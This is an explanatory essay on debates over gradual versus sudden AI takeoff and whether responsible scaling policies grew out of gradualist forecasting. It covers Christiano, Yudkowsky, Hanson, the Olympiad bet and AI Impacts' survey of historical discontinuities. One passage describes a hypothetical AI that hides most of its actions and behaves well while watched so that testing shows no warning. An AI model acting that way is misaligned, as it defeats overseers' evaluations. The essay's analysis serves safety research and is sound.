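# Arguments for Gradual AI Progress and the Origin of Responsible Scaling Policies

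## Gradual progress, scaling policies and the claim that one led to the other

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) states which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop until those protections improve. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first RSP on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a general description of the idea. By then researchers had argued for some fifteen years about whether AI would grow powerful gradually, with each system only a little stronger than the last, or jump ahead with little warning. This section examines the claim that RSPs grew out of the gradual view.

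Scaling policies fit with the expectation of gradual progress. A developer that plans to test its models, and to stop when a test shows danger, is relying on seeing a mild form of the danger before the catastrophic form. But this fit does not show that one idea led to the other, and people have used "gradual" for several different forecasts.

### What a responsible scaling policy is

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in 2023 by ARC Evals (now METR), defines an RSP as a policy that specifies the level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. The policy also specifies the "conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue" deploying AI systems or scaling up their capabilities until those measures improve. ARC Evals used "scaling" to cover better tools, prompts and fine-tuning methods as well as larger training runs. It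 wanted a good policy to have five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. For example, if a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a bioweapon, a developer with such a policy would have to keep users from getting that help and keep thieves from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). If it could not secure the weights, it would build no more such models until it could.

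In September 2023 ARC Evals was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. ARC Evals mainly studied whether agents built on language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It became independent at the end of that year and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is a company that competes at the frontier of the field.

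### Takeoff: continuous, slow, distant

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to vastly greater capability and impact. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates a capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level) from an impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world grows). The two can happen at different speeds, since a model could improve enormously inside a laboratory years before it changed hospitals or factories.

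People have measured takeoff in incompatible ways, and Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects the main ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

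A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes a period when the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today, and then faster still. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. On Bostrom's timescales, the same events could easily count as moderate.

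A continuous takeoff is something else again. Barnett defines it as one in which the development of powerful AI roughly follows the path that an observer would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. He got there by turning round a definition from AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the earlier trend, and gives its size in years of past progress. If a measure has risen by ten points a year and one invention adds two hundred points at a stroke, the discontinuity is worth about twenty years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

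Barnett saw a problem with his own definition, since the answer depends on which period of the past one extrapolates. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a careful forecaster in 1800 would have been wrong even though progress made no sudden jump. A more concrete version is more useful for a policy built on testing. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems exist before each new level of capability arrives, so someone can examine the weaker system first.

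Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, slow if it takes a long time once it starts, and distant if it won't start for a long time. Forecasters usually discuss distance under the name "timelines". Progress can have any combination of these properties. Generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and faces that could almost pass for photographs by late 2018. No single project made a large jump ahead, yet the whole change took only about four years. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from computing trends, expected a similar pattern for AI in general. According to Astral Codex Ten, he forecast in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous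 but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) that people take "slow takeoff" to mean a distant one. He would "weakly expect" a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average than a sharp one, because each generation of AI would help build the next from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers would not seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end. A person can therefore believe in continuous takeoff and still not expect a leisurely transition.

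### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Christiano

The dispute took its lasting form in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) consists mostly of those posts and a later summary by Kaj Sotala. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities explosively.

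Hanson opened on 12 November by asking whether anyone would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The next day he offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, understood in 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people who improve computers. His team gave a famous demonstration of the results in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team's AI should escape the same limit.

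Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a team improves one of its tools by 50%. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team gets 25% better and the process could well continue. Engelbart could make it quicker to copy and paste a sentence, but he could not improve the part of the brain that thinks of the sentence. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving its own thinking.

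Much of this argument concerned who would end up ahead. Yudkowsky thought that one project could outrun the rest of the world, while Hanson thought that the lead of early adopters had been shrinking with each great economic transition. As evidence, Hanson pointed out that Western Europe held about 18% of the world's population in 1500, before it became the first region to industrialise, and holds about 4% now. But as Barnett points out, Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. In 2008, then, the gradual side expected a widely shared transition, possibly a very quick one.

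Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be emulations of scanned human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. Partly for that reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, the "gradualist torch" passed to Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on 24 February 2018, he mainly argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one. He held this view with moderate confidence, and Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano shifted the focus of the argument from who would win to what would exist beforehand, which is the question that matters to a developer deciding whether tests will give it warning.

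Alexander also explains why safety researchers cared so much about takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. People can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and involve governments, though with many competing actors nobody is in full control. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, so the theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready in advance, without trial and error. But the link between gradual takeoff and testing predates Christiano's essay. According to Barnett, Bostrom had already observed that a takeoff lasting decades would let people test incrementally more powerful technologies. This complicates the claim that scaling policies came from Christiano's forecasting in particular.

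### Effective compute

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train a model. By itself it understates progress, because researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from less calculation. The slide deck on the compute-centric view therefore multiplies compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". Suppose that in one year a developer triples the compute it trains with and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Each unit of compute then achieves what three did before, so effective compute has grown ninefold. Two years at that pace would give a factor of 81.

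Anthropic adopted the same unit, effective compute, to decide how often to test its models. If the developer in the example tested after every threefold rise in raw computation, it would test once a year. Its effective compute triples in six months, so by that measure it would test twice a year.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, though, and a smooth rise in that input does not guarantee a smooth rise in any particular skill. The slide deck assumes that effective compute determines capability. Even if it does, a model's ability to plan a cyberattack could stay near zero for several rounds of training and then climb steeply. A testing schedule based on effective compute therefore also requires an assumption about how quickly dangerous skills appear.

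### How to test the claim of origin

Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that scaling policies descend from gradualist forecasting. The first is that the policies rely, openly or implicitly, on the forecasters' premise that weaker and less dangerous systems will arrive first. The second is a link between the two bodies of work, ideally people who worked on the forecasts and then on the policies. Christiano is the obvious candidate, since he wrote the 2018 essay and founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals. The third is the design of the policies. If testing at intervals and pausing at a threshold would make no sense to someone who expected sudden jumps, then the designers must have held something like the gradual view, whether or not they mentioned it.

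The argument from design is weaker than it first looks. The policy would fail if a model went from harmless to catastrophic between two tests, so it does need some continuity. But it needs only enough that dangerous skills do not grow past the developer's safety margin between one test and the next. It does not require world output to double over any particular period. Someone who thought sudden jumps quite likely might still prefer regular tests to none, as a partial safeguard.

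Shared premises are even weaker evidence that one led to the other, because at OpenAI a similar premise supported a different strategy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that a slow takeoff gives people longer to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, which is very close to the reasoning behind a testing policy. But at OpenAI the premise was used to support building AGI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), in which two outsiders try to state the strongest case for OpenAI's strategy, argues that a takeoff that starts early is more likely to be slow, because developers have less spare computing power to suddenly apply to a new method. The post also suggests that leading developers could slow down together once an evaluation revealed dangerous capabilities. So by the middle of 2023, the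 gradual premise and the idea of a test that triggers a slowdown had already appeared together in a discussion of a different laboratory, and both could have reached the first scaling policies through general conversation in the field. Testing in stages is also ordinary practice in medicine and aviation, so the idea doesn't depend on a theory of AI takeoff.

The order of publication is at least compatible with the claim. These are the main works:

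- February 2018: Christiano, *Takeoff speeds*
- February 2018: AI Impacts, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*
- February 2020: Barnett, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*
- April 2020: AI Impacts, *Discontinuous progress in history*
- September 2020: Ajeya Cotra, draft report on forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors
- November 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano, written exchange on takeoff speeds
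- June 2023: Tom Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic, first *Responsible Scaling Policy*
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals (now METR), *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*

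## The conceptual argument: Christiano's case against a sudden jump

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He similarly predicts that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling. The word "complete" excludes a four-year period in which output doubles only because of an explosion in the last year, since that year would itself be the first one-year doubling, with no slower doubling before it.

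Christiano at first said that crossing this threshold would break any plausible historical precedent, but he withdrew the claim after Daniel Kokotajlo checked it for AI Impacts. Kokotajlo looked for periods when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found an apparent case around the start of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, though records from that time are sparse. Christiano was sceptical of the numbers but accepted the correction, and redescribed a fast takeoff as something like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

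### Why a slow takeoff means more change beforehand

Christiano compared fast and slow takeoffs that reach incredibly powerful AI on the same date. In a fast takeoff, as he pictured it, weaker systems have had some effect by then, but nothing comparable to the final one, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In a slow takeoff, very powerful AI comes first and raises growth to perhaps 50% a year. He thought growth would probably then take years, rather than months or decades, to reach 100%. A slow takeoff therefore brings far more change before incredibly powerful AI arrives. He expected plans for AI safety to play out in a world where everything was already going crazy. People who believed in a fast takeoff, he wrote, were imagining a world much like 2018 in which one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

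Yudkowsky objected to fixing the date on which superintelligence becomes reachable, because that date itself depends on who is right. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today, so he found it disingenuous to describe their view as the one with more impact sooner. He wrote a running commentary on the essay on 14 September 2021 and then debated Christiano. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

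He also rejected the forecast Christiano attributed to his side. Yudkowsky expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody, with no period of 3,000% growth. If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it. The test is therefore lopsided, because economic statistics from an ordinary year could confirm Christiano's prediction, but Yudkowsky's could be confirmed only after everyone was dead.

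### The core argument

Christiano claims that a slightly worse AI will come before the powerful one, since a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build. He also claims that the slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, the slightly worse AI starts transforming the world first. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on, so the supposed jump becomes a series of steps.

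Christiano gave an economic reason why someone would build the worse versions. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of absurd profits.

Both premises are generalisations from how technology usually develops. In a short post that accompanied the essay, Christiano wrote that the argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The conclusion therefore depends on AI resembling the many technologies that improve by steps more than it resembles the atomic bomb. It also depends on how much earlier the weaker system arrives. The output test requires a gap of years, but the premise that someone builds a worse version first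 would be true even if the gap were a single day.

Yudkowsky objected to exactly these points. He agreed that one can always look back over a development history and find a system that foreshadowed the final one, but he thought this tells us very little about effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical at the University of Chicago, it was a pile of uranium that was almost critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, though none flew at a fifth of the final plane's speed.

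He objected that the second premise treats several different quantities as if they moved together. An AI's technical ideas produce a certain quality of thinking, which has some effect on the world, and a small gap in technique can become an enormous gap in effect. AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's value, or which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of the transactions.

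One of his examples matters for anyone who plans to rely on testing. Before an AI exists that can hide its actions from its programmers completely, there will be one that can hide 95% of them. That AI will not try anything, because it expects to be caught. A still weaker AI, which only half understands its situation and avoids some things that its operators would notice and dislike, will probably please them, since it seems to have learned good behaviour. So a developer could test a series of steadily more dangerous systems and see no warning sign, even though no underlying ability had jumped. Yudkowsky allowed that the operators might instead become alarmed and pull back to fix the problem, but he thought they would fail and somebody else would proceed. A scaling policy needs a warning that people can recognise and act on, but Christiano's first premise, even if correct, guarantees only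 that there will be a weaker system to examine.

In the conversation that followed, Christiano said he had no strong view about whether precursors contain 90% of the technology. His claim was about what earlier systems could do. He argued that if the final system can improve itself to world-ending power in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would already have done it. He thought Go had jumped with AlphaGo because the field went from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. He guessed that spending on AI research was then around $10 billion a year, expected it to reach trillions before the end, and argued that nobody can easily leap ahead of an industry that has spent so much. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion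 in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky returned to this point the next day. Large total investment in a field did not impress him, because inventions often come from a corner of the field where hardly anyone is investing. The world was spending heavily on travelling machines when the Wright brothers flew, and on military research when a few physicists worked out the bomb. For Christiano to be right, he argued, nobody can be able to spend $1 billion on the path that leads to powerful AI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. That requires everyone to know the right path already and several rich competitors to be on it. Yudkowsky could imagine this, since chip manufacturing works roughly that way, but he refused to accept it as the default. How often "usually" holds therefore depends on how crowded the field is exactly where the breakthrough occurs.

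### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered the comparison with apes the best argument for a jump. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet humans went to the Moon while chimpanzees had no noticeable effect on the planet. If AI development follows the same course, developers will build something like a chimpanzee, which is commercially useless, and soon afterwards something like a human.

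Christiano answers that evolution selected for individual fitness rather than usefulness, and that the human capacity for science and industry was almost an accidental by-product. Features that nobody is optimising often change abruptly, in technology as well as in nature. But AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly, so he expected it to climb steadily.

He also argued that the apes provide only limited evidence. Suppose you think, before looking at any apes, that there is a 50% chance evolution would produce a jump merely because it was optimising for something else. A jump is then at least 50% likely even if intelligence is inherently smooth, so observing one can at most double the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy. The more likely this explanation seemed beforehand, the weaker the evidence from apes.

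Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, pointing out that evolution worked differently shows only that AI might go differently, and Christiano then treats smooth progress as established. He thought the evolution of humans from apes was positive evidence that small changes to the design of a mind can open up many domains together, whatever evolution was aiming for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities at once. Brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants.

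Probably the most helpful response comes from a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an Alignment Forum post that discusses Christiano's reply. The commenter wrote that there were of course simple changes that made chimpanzees better at accumulating culture, or humans would not have evolved. The important question is whether AI developers will continually look for all the simple and powerful changes to their systems. If they do, they will find each one early, while the rest of the system is still weak, so its effect will be modest. This again depends on how crowded the field is.

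### A missing ingredient and the threshold of generality

Another argument for a jump is that AGI needs a "secret sauce", one key insight without which nothing works very well. Christiano replied that this pattern is not common in the history of technology, that past AI applications owed rather little to single insights, and that he would love to see the best examples. Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, the transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He said AlphaFold 2 had shocked people in the field even after its predecessor had shocked them.

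Christiano accepted that a single trick often turns a failing project into a working one, but not at the frontier, where the leading teams have already found the easy improvements. He doubted that the transformer would show up as much of a jump on a graph compared with continuing to make models larger, though he admitted this was partly a guess because he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky answered that his view did not require a jump on such graphs. The world-ending technology might begin by doing nothing special on the tasks people were measuring, and generalise to unpopular tasks on which it improved much faster. This is a fair point about measurement, and a problem for a testing policy, which can only include tasks that somebody thought of. It also makes his view very hard to refute in advance.

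Some people expect a jump at a "universality threshold". Below it a system gets stuck, and above it the system can keep learning by itself until it reaches very high capability. Christiano thought this picture comes from imagining a weak AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks to zero. He argued that designers want useful systems, so if universality is so valuable, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first universal AIs will be weak in other respects. He suspected that developers could already have built universal AIs in 2018, but hadn't because the results would have been too slow to be very useful.

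Yudkowsky found the first part of this very plausible. He expected people to reach AGI long before they built anything as complicated as a chimpanzee. But he denied that this implied years of delay, because the owners of an exciting new system could put a hundred times more computation into it. A newly general AI might also have skills that our ancestors lacked when they first started to think deeply. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, could already write code.

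Christiano similarly said he did not yet understand the argument that understanding "clicks", going from very little to nearly everything because all facts are entangled. He was unsure there was anything in it. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, successive OpenAI language models, when many abilities had seemed to click at once.

### Self-improvement

Christiano argued that recursive self-improvement would develop like other technologies, with AI that is mediocre at improving itself arriving before AI that is great at it.

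Yudkowsky considered this the clearest error in the essay, because feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. With a factor of 0.999, ten thousand generations shrink the neutron population to less than 0.005% of its original size. With a factor of 1.001, they multiply it almost 22,000 times. A tiny difference in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction runs away. He thought mediocre self-improvement might come a month or an hour before great self-improvement, and that it made little difference which.

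Christiano replied that at some point AI will make the whole field, humans and machines together, twice as productive at further AI research. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, then three months. He argued that AI could overtake human researchers as soon as it could double its ability in about a year, which is roughly the human pace, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once it could do so in ten seconds. Cultural evolution likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, well before culture became enormously faster.

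This is a good argument about timing, but it still predicts an explosion. In the idealised case, doubling times of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings take place within two years even though the process is continuous. Christiano and Yudkowsky differed over how much visible progress comes before the explosion. In Christiano's version, a developer that tests its models every few months would have time for several rounds of tests while AI is taking over the research. Yudkowsky's scenario of a month, or even an hour, would fit between two rounds.

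Christiano did describe one way his assumptions could lead to a sudden takeoff. Suppose people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and one day that changed. He thought a hard takeoff would then be very likely, because the capability would have been building up unused.

The discussion then stalled on whether AI research has a "speed" at all. Yudkowsky did not know what to put on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or how the quality of results changes when spending stays fixed. In Go, for example, one could track how fast Elo ratings (a standard score of playing strength) rise. Yudkowsky answered that this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Later forecasters used effective compute to model takeoff, and Anthropic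 used it to schedule its tests. Effective compute depends on Christiano's first measure, so anyone who shares Yudkowsky's doubt will have little faith in Anthropic's schedule.

### Profits, deployment and the human bottleneck

The rest of the essay covers smaller arguments, not all of which mattered to Yudkowsky. He agreed with Christiano that AGI was unlikely to arrive as a by-product of some other project, because it is easier to build on purpose. He also dismissed the argument that output will leap once the last human leaves a process. Christiano had replied to that argument that by then humans would be improving the output only modestly, so removing them would not suddenly clear a bottleneck.

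Deployment got more attention. One argument for a jump was that today's AI takes years to spread through the economy, whereas a very powerful AI could deploy itself. Christiano gave his usual reply that AIs of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to deploy. Yudkowsky thought the delay came mostly from regulation and bureaucracy, which do not give way gradually. He argued that if governments cared that much about doubling world output, they could already open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't. Likewise, if AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, hardly anybody would notice, because approval takes years. So he thought the economy might stay on trend through a great deal of technical progress, until an AI no longer needed permission.

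Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about the investment argument, which assumes that whoever builds a somewhat weaker AI can also control it and make money with it. He expected sensible developers to hold back a system strong enough to transform the world, because it would already be close to improving itself out of control. On that view, the weaker versions would exist but would not earn the profits Christiano expected.

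These objections weaken the output test more than the idea of examining weaker systems first. If regulation keeps a capable AI out of the economy for three years, its effects won't appear in output statistics, but its developer will have had three years to study it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the same test, makes this point without discussing catastrophe. AI could improve gradually and still make up a tiny share of the economy until shortly before it dominates, so output would grow fast even though the technology had improved slowly.

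### How much probability he left for a jump

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning any takeoff that fails his output test, at about 30%. He gave the stranger world that Yudkowsky imagines maybe 10 to 20%. In a later comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he raised the first estimate to between 40 and 50%, and added that nearly all of this probability now lay close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for AI that "teleports" from negligible to overwhelming had kept falling and was under 10%.

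A simple model in the comment shows where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling of world output comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little growth in human output, that would be a full doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow.

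If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes sooner, when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the four years before that, the total rises only from about 1 to 1.5, so no four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as fast. Growth is just as continuous in this case as in the first.

Christiano thought that the economic output of AI was growing faster than threefold a year when he wrote the comment. He expected several things to slow this growth. Humans and AI would probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, computers would remain scarce, and investment could not keep growing at the same rate. But most AI labour might go into AI research, where few humans work, and speed up growth early on. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by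 others.

The under-10% figure matters much more for a policy of testing than the 40 to 50%, because testing depends on weaker systems coming first, not on any particular rate of economic growth.

### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky said that events had already turned out even further from Hanson's position than he himself had predicted, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who found Hanson convincing. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. He asked for predictions that could be checked.

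Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their expectations for Codex. Christiano predicted that it would ramp up quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year in value and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. They also discussed economic growth, and Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in a year, clearly due to AI, would look much more like Christiano's future than his own. But when they looked for an event that would favour Yudkowsky, most of the candidates also involved the end of the world. He held that the decisive step was the first system to reach "the real core of generality", and that not much time would pass after it. Christiano was willing to accept a disagreement with no observable consequences in the meantime, provided that Yudkowsky stopped claiming credit for successful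 predictions.

So they could not settle whether a core of generality exists, how crowded the field around it would be, or whether it makes sense to speak of a rate of AI progress. No experiment available in 2021 gave evidence about the first two. They eventually found one disagreement they could express in numbers.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary school students, with six hard problems set over two days. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the final terms, with Christiano giving an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and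 a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. He put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and said those results would not change his mind.

Christiano gave gold the higher probability because it is easier for machines than it sounds. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four problems out of six, and some problems that require insight from humans can be solved by brute calculation. An AI would also have four contests to try, so it could get lucky with the selection of problems. A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a related competition commented that the two probabilities should be even further apart, because in a year like 2015 a specialised program might solve five of the problems and be nowhere near solving the sixth.

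An AI system reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and both OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025. The deadline had been somewhat ambiguous because Yudkowsky had referred to the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for systems built before the 2025 contest. Christiano discussed the mismatch on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It turned out not to matter, and according to a comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

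Yudkowsky won. He had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two, or one bit of information. (Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92% to 84%, or about an eighth of a bit.) A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand, and who takes the result at face value, should now trust Yudkowsky two to one. But that may be too much. One commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

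He had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He thought a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth improvement in models. He would change his views somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem.

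He had also said that the result would be weak evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The move from silver one year to gold the next looks rather gradual, although two contests are too few to establish a trend. Both men could fit the outcome into their accounts, Yudkowsky as another surprise for people who expect smooth progress and Christiano as fast progress in a field that had received little funding.

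Christiano's explanation is the less comforting of the two for a developer that relies on tests. Many dangerous skills are ones that few people have deliberately tried to train into a model. If such neglected skills improve fastest once somebody spends money on them, a developer could see reassuring results for several years and then have very little time between the first bad result and a serious one.

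## The historical survey: AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technologies

Christiano's case depends on the claim that technologies have usually improved gradually. By the time he wrote, other researchers had spent three years collecting exceptions. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* first appeared in February 2015 and was last substantially revised in April 2020. Its primary authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also found the agricultural exception to Christiano's output test. According to Discover magazine, the founders of AI Impacts came from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and the University of California, Berkeley, so the project was not simply a product of the gradualist side.

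The researchers wanted a base rate for sudden jumps across technologies. If such jumps are rare, a forecaster should begin with a low probability of one in AI, then adjust for whatever is unusual about AI.

### How to turn a jump into years

The researchers collected around ninety suggestions by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offering bounties of $50 to $500 for good examples. At the end of 2019, they had still not looked into or finished about fifty of them. For each technology they investigated, they had to choose what to measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. Possible measures include the cotton that one worker gins in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and even the number of injuries.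 The choice often depended on which old figures they could find.

They then worked out how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. They assumed that progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they used the average rate over a period they picked by eye. If progress seemed to have moved to a faster rate, they started a new trend at the third point, so it took two jumps in a row to change what they expected next.

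Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year, its last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and a new invention reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the researchers subtract elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once does not count as a jump. For the same reason, Christiano's one route to a hard takeoff, in which people hold back from using AI in AI research and then suddenly start, might not count as a jump.

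AI Impacts classed a discontinuity as moderate if it represented 10 to 100 years of progress, and as large if it represented more. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real surprise, and if so labelled the discontinuity "robust". Columbus's second voyage to America shows why this label was needed. It was so much faster than his first that it represented 1,465 years of progress in crossing the Atlantic. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes the difference to causes such as random variation, a more experienced crew, and his having set out for America only on the second voyage.

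### Nuclear weapons as a worked case

The standard measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Relative effectiveness rose from around 0.5 for gunpowder to around 2 for the best chemical explosives over about a thousand years. Fat Man, a 1945 atomic bomb, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

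Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, or roughly one every five hundred years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a discontinuity of around 7,000 years. The researchers also tried a straight line, and an exponential curve that left out early gunpowder, and both still gave discontinuities of more than 3,000 years.

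The result is very different for explosive power per dollar, since nothing suggests that the first atomic bombs were cheaper by this measure than conventional explosives. In 2014 prices, AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Fat Man reportedly cost about $25 million to build, or $335 million in 2014 prices, and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to nearly $17,000 per ton. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests raises the figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices from which to calculate a trend.

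### Ten large, clear jumps

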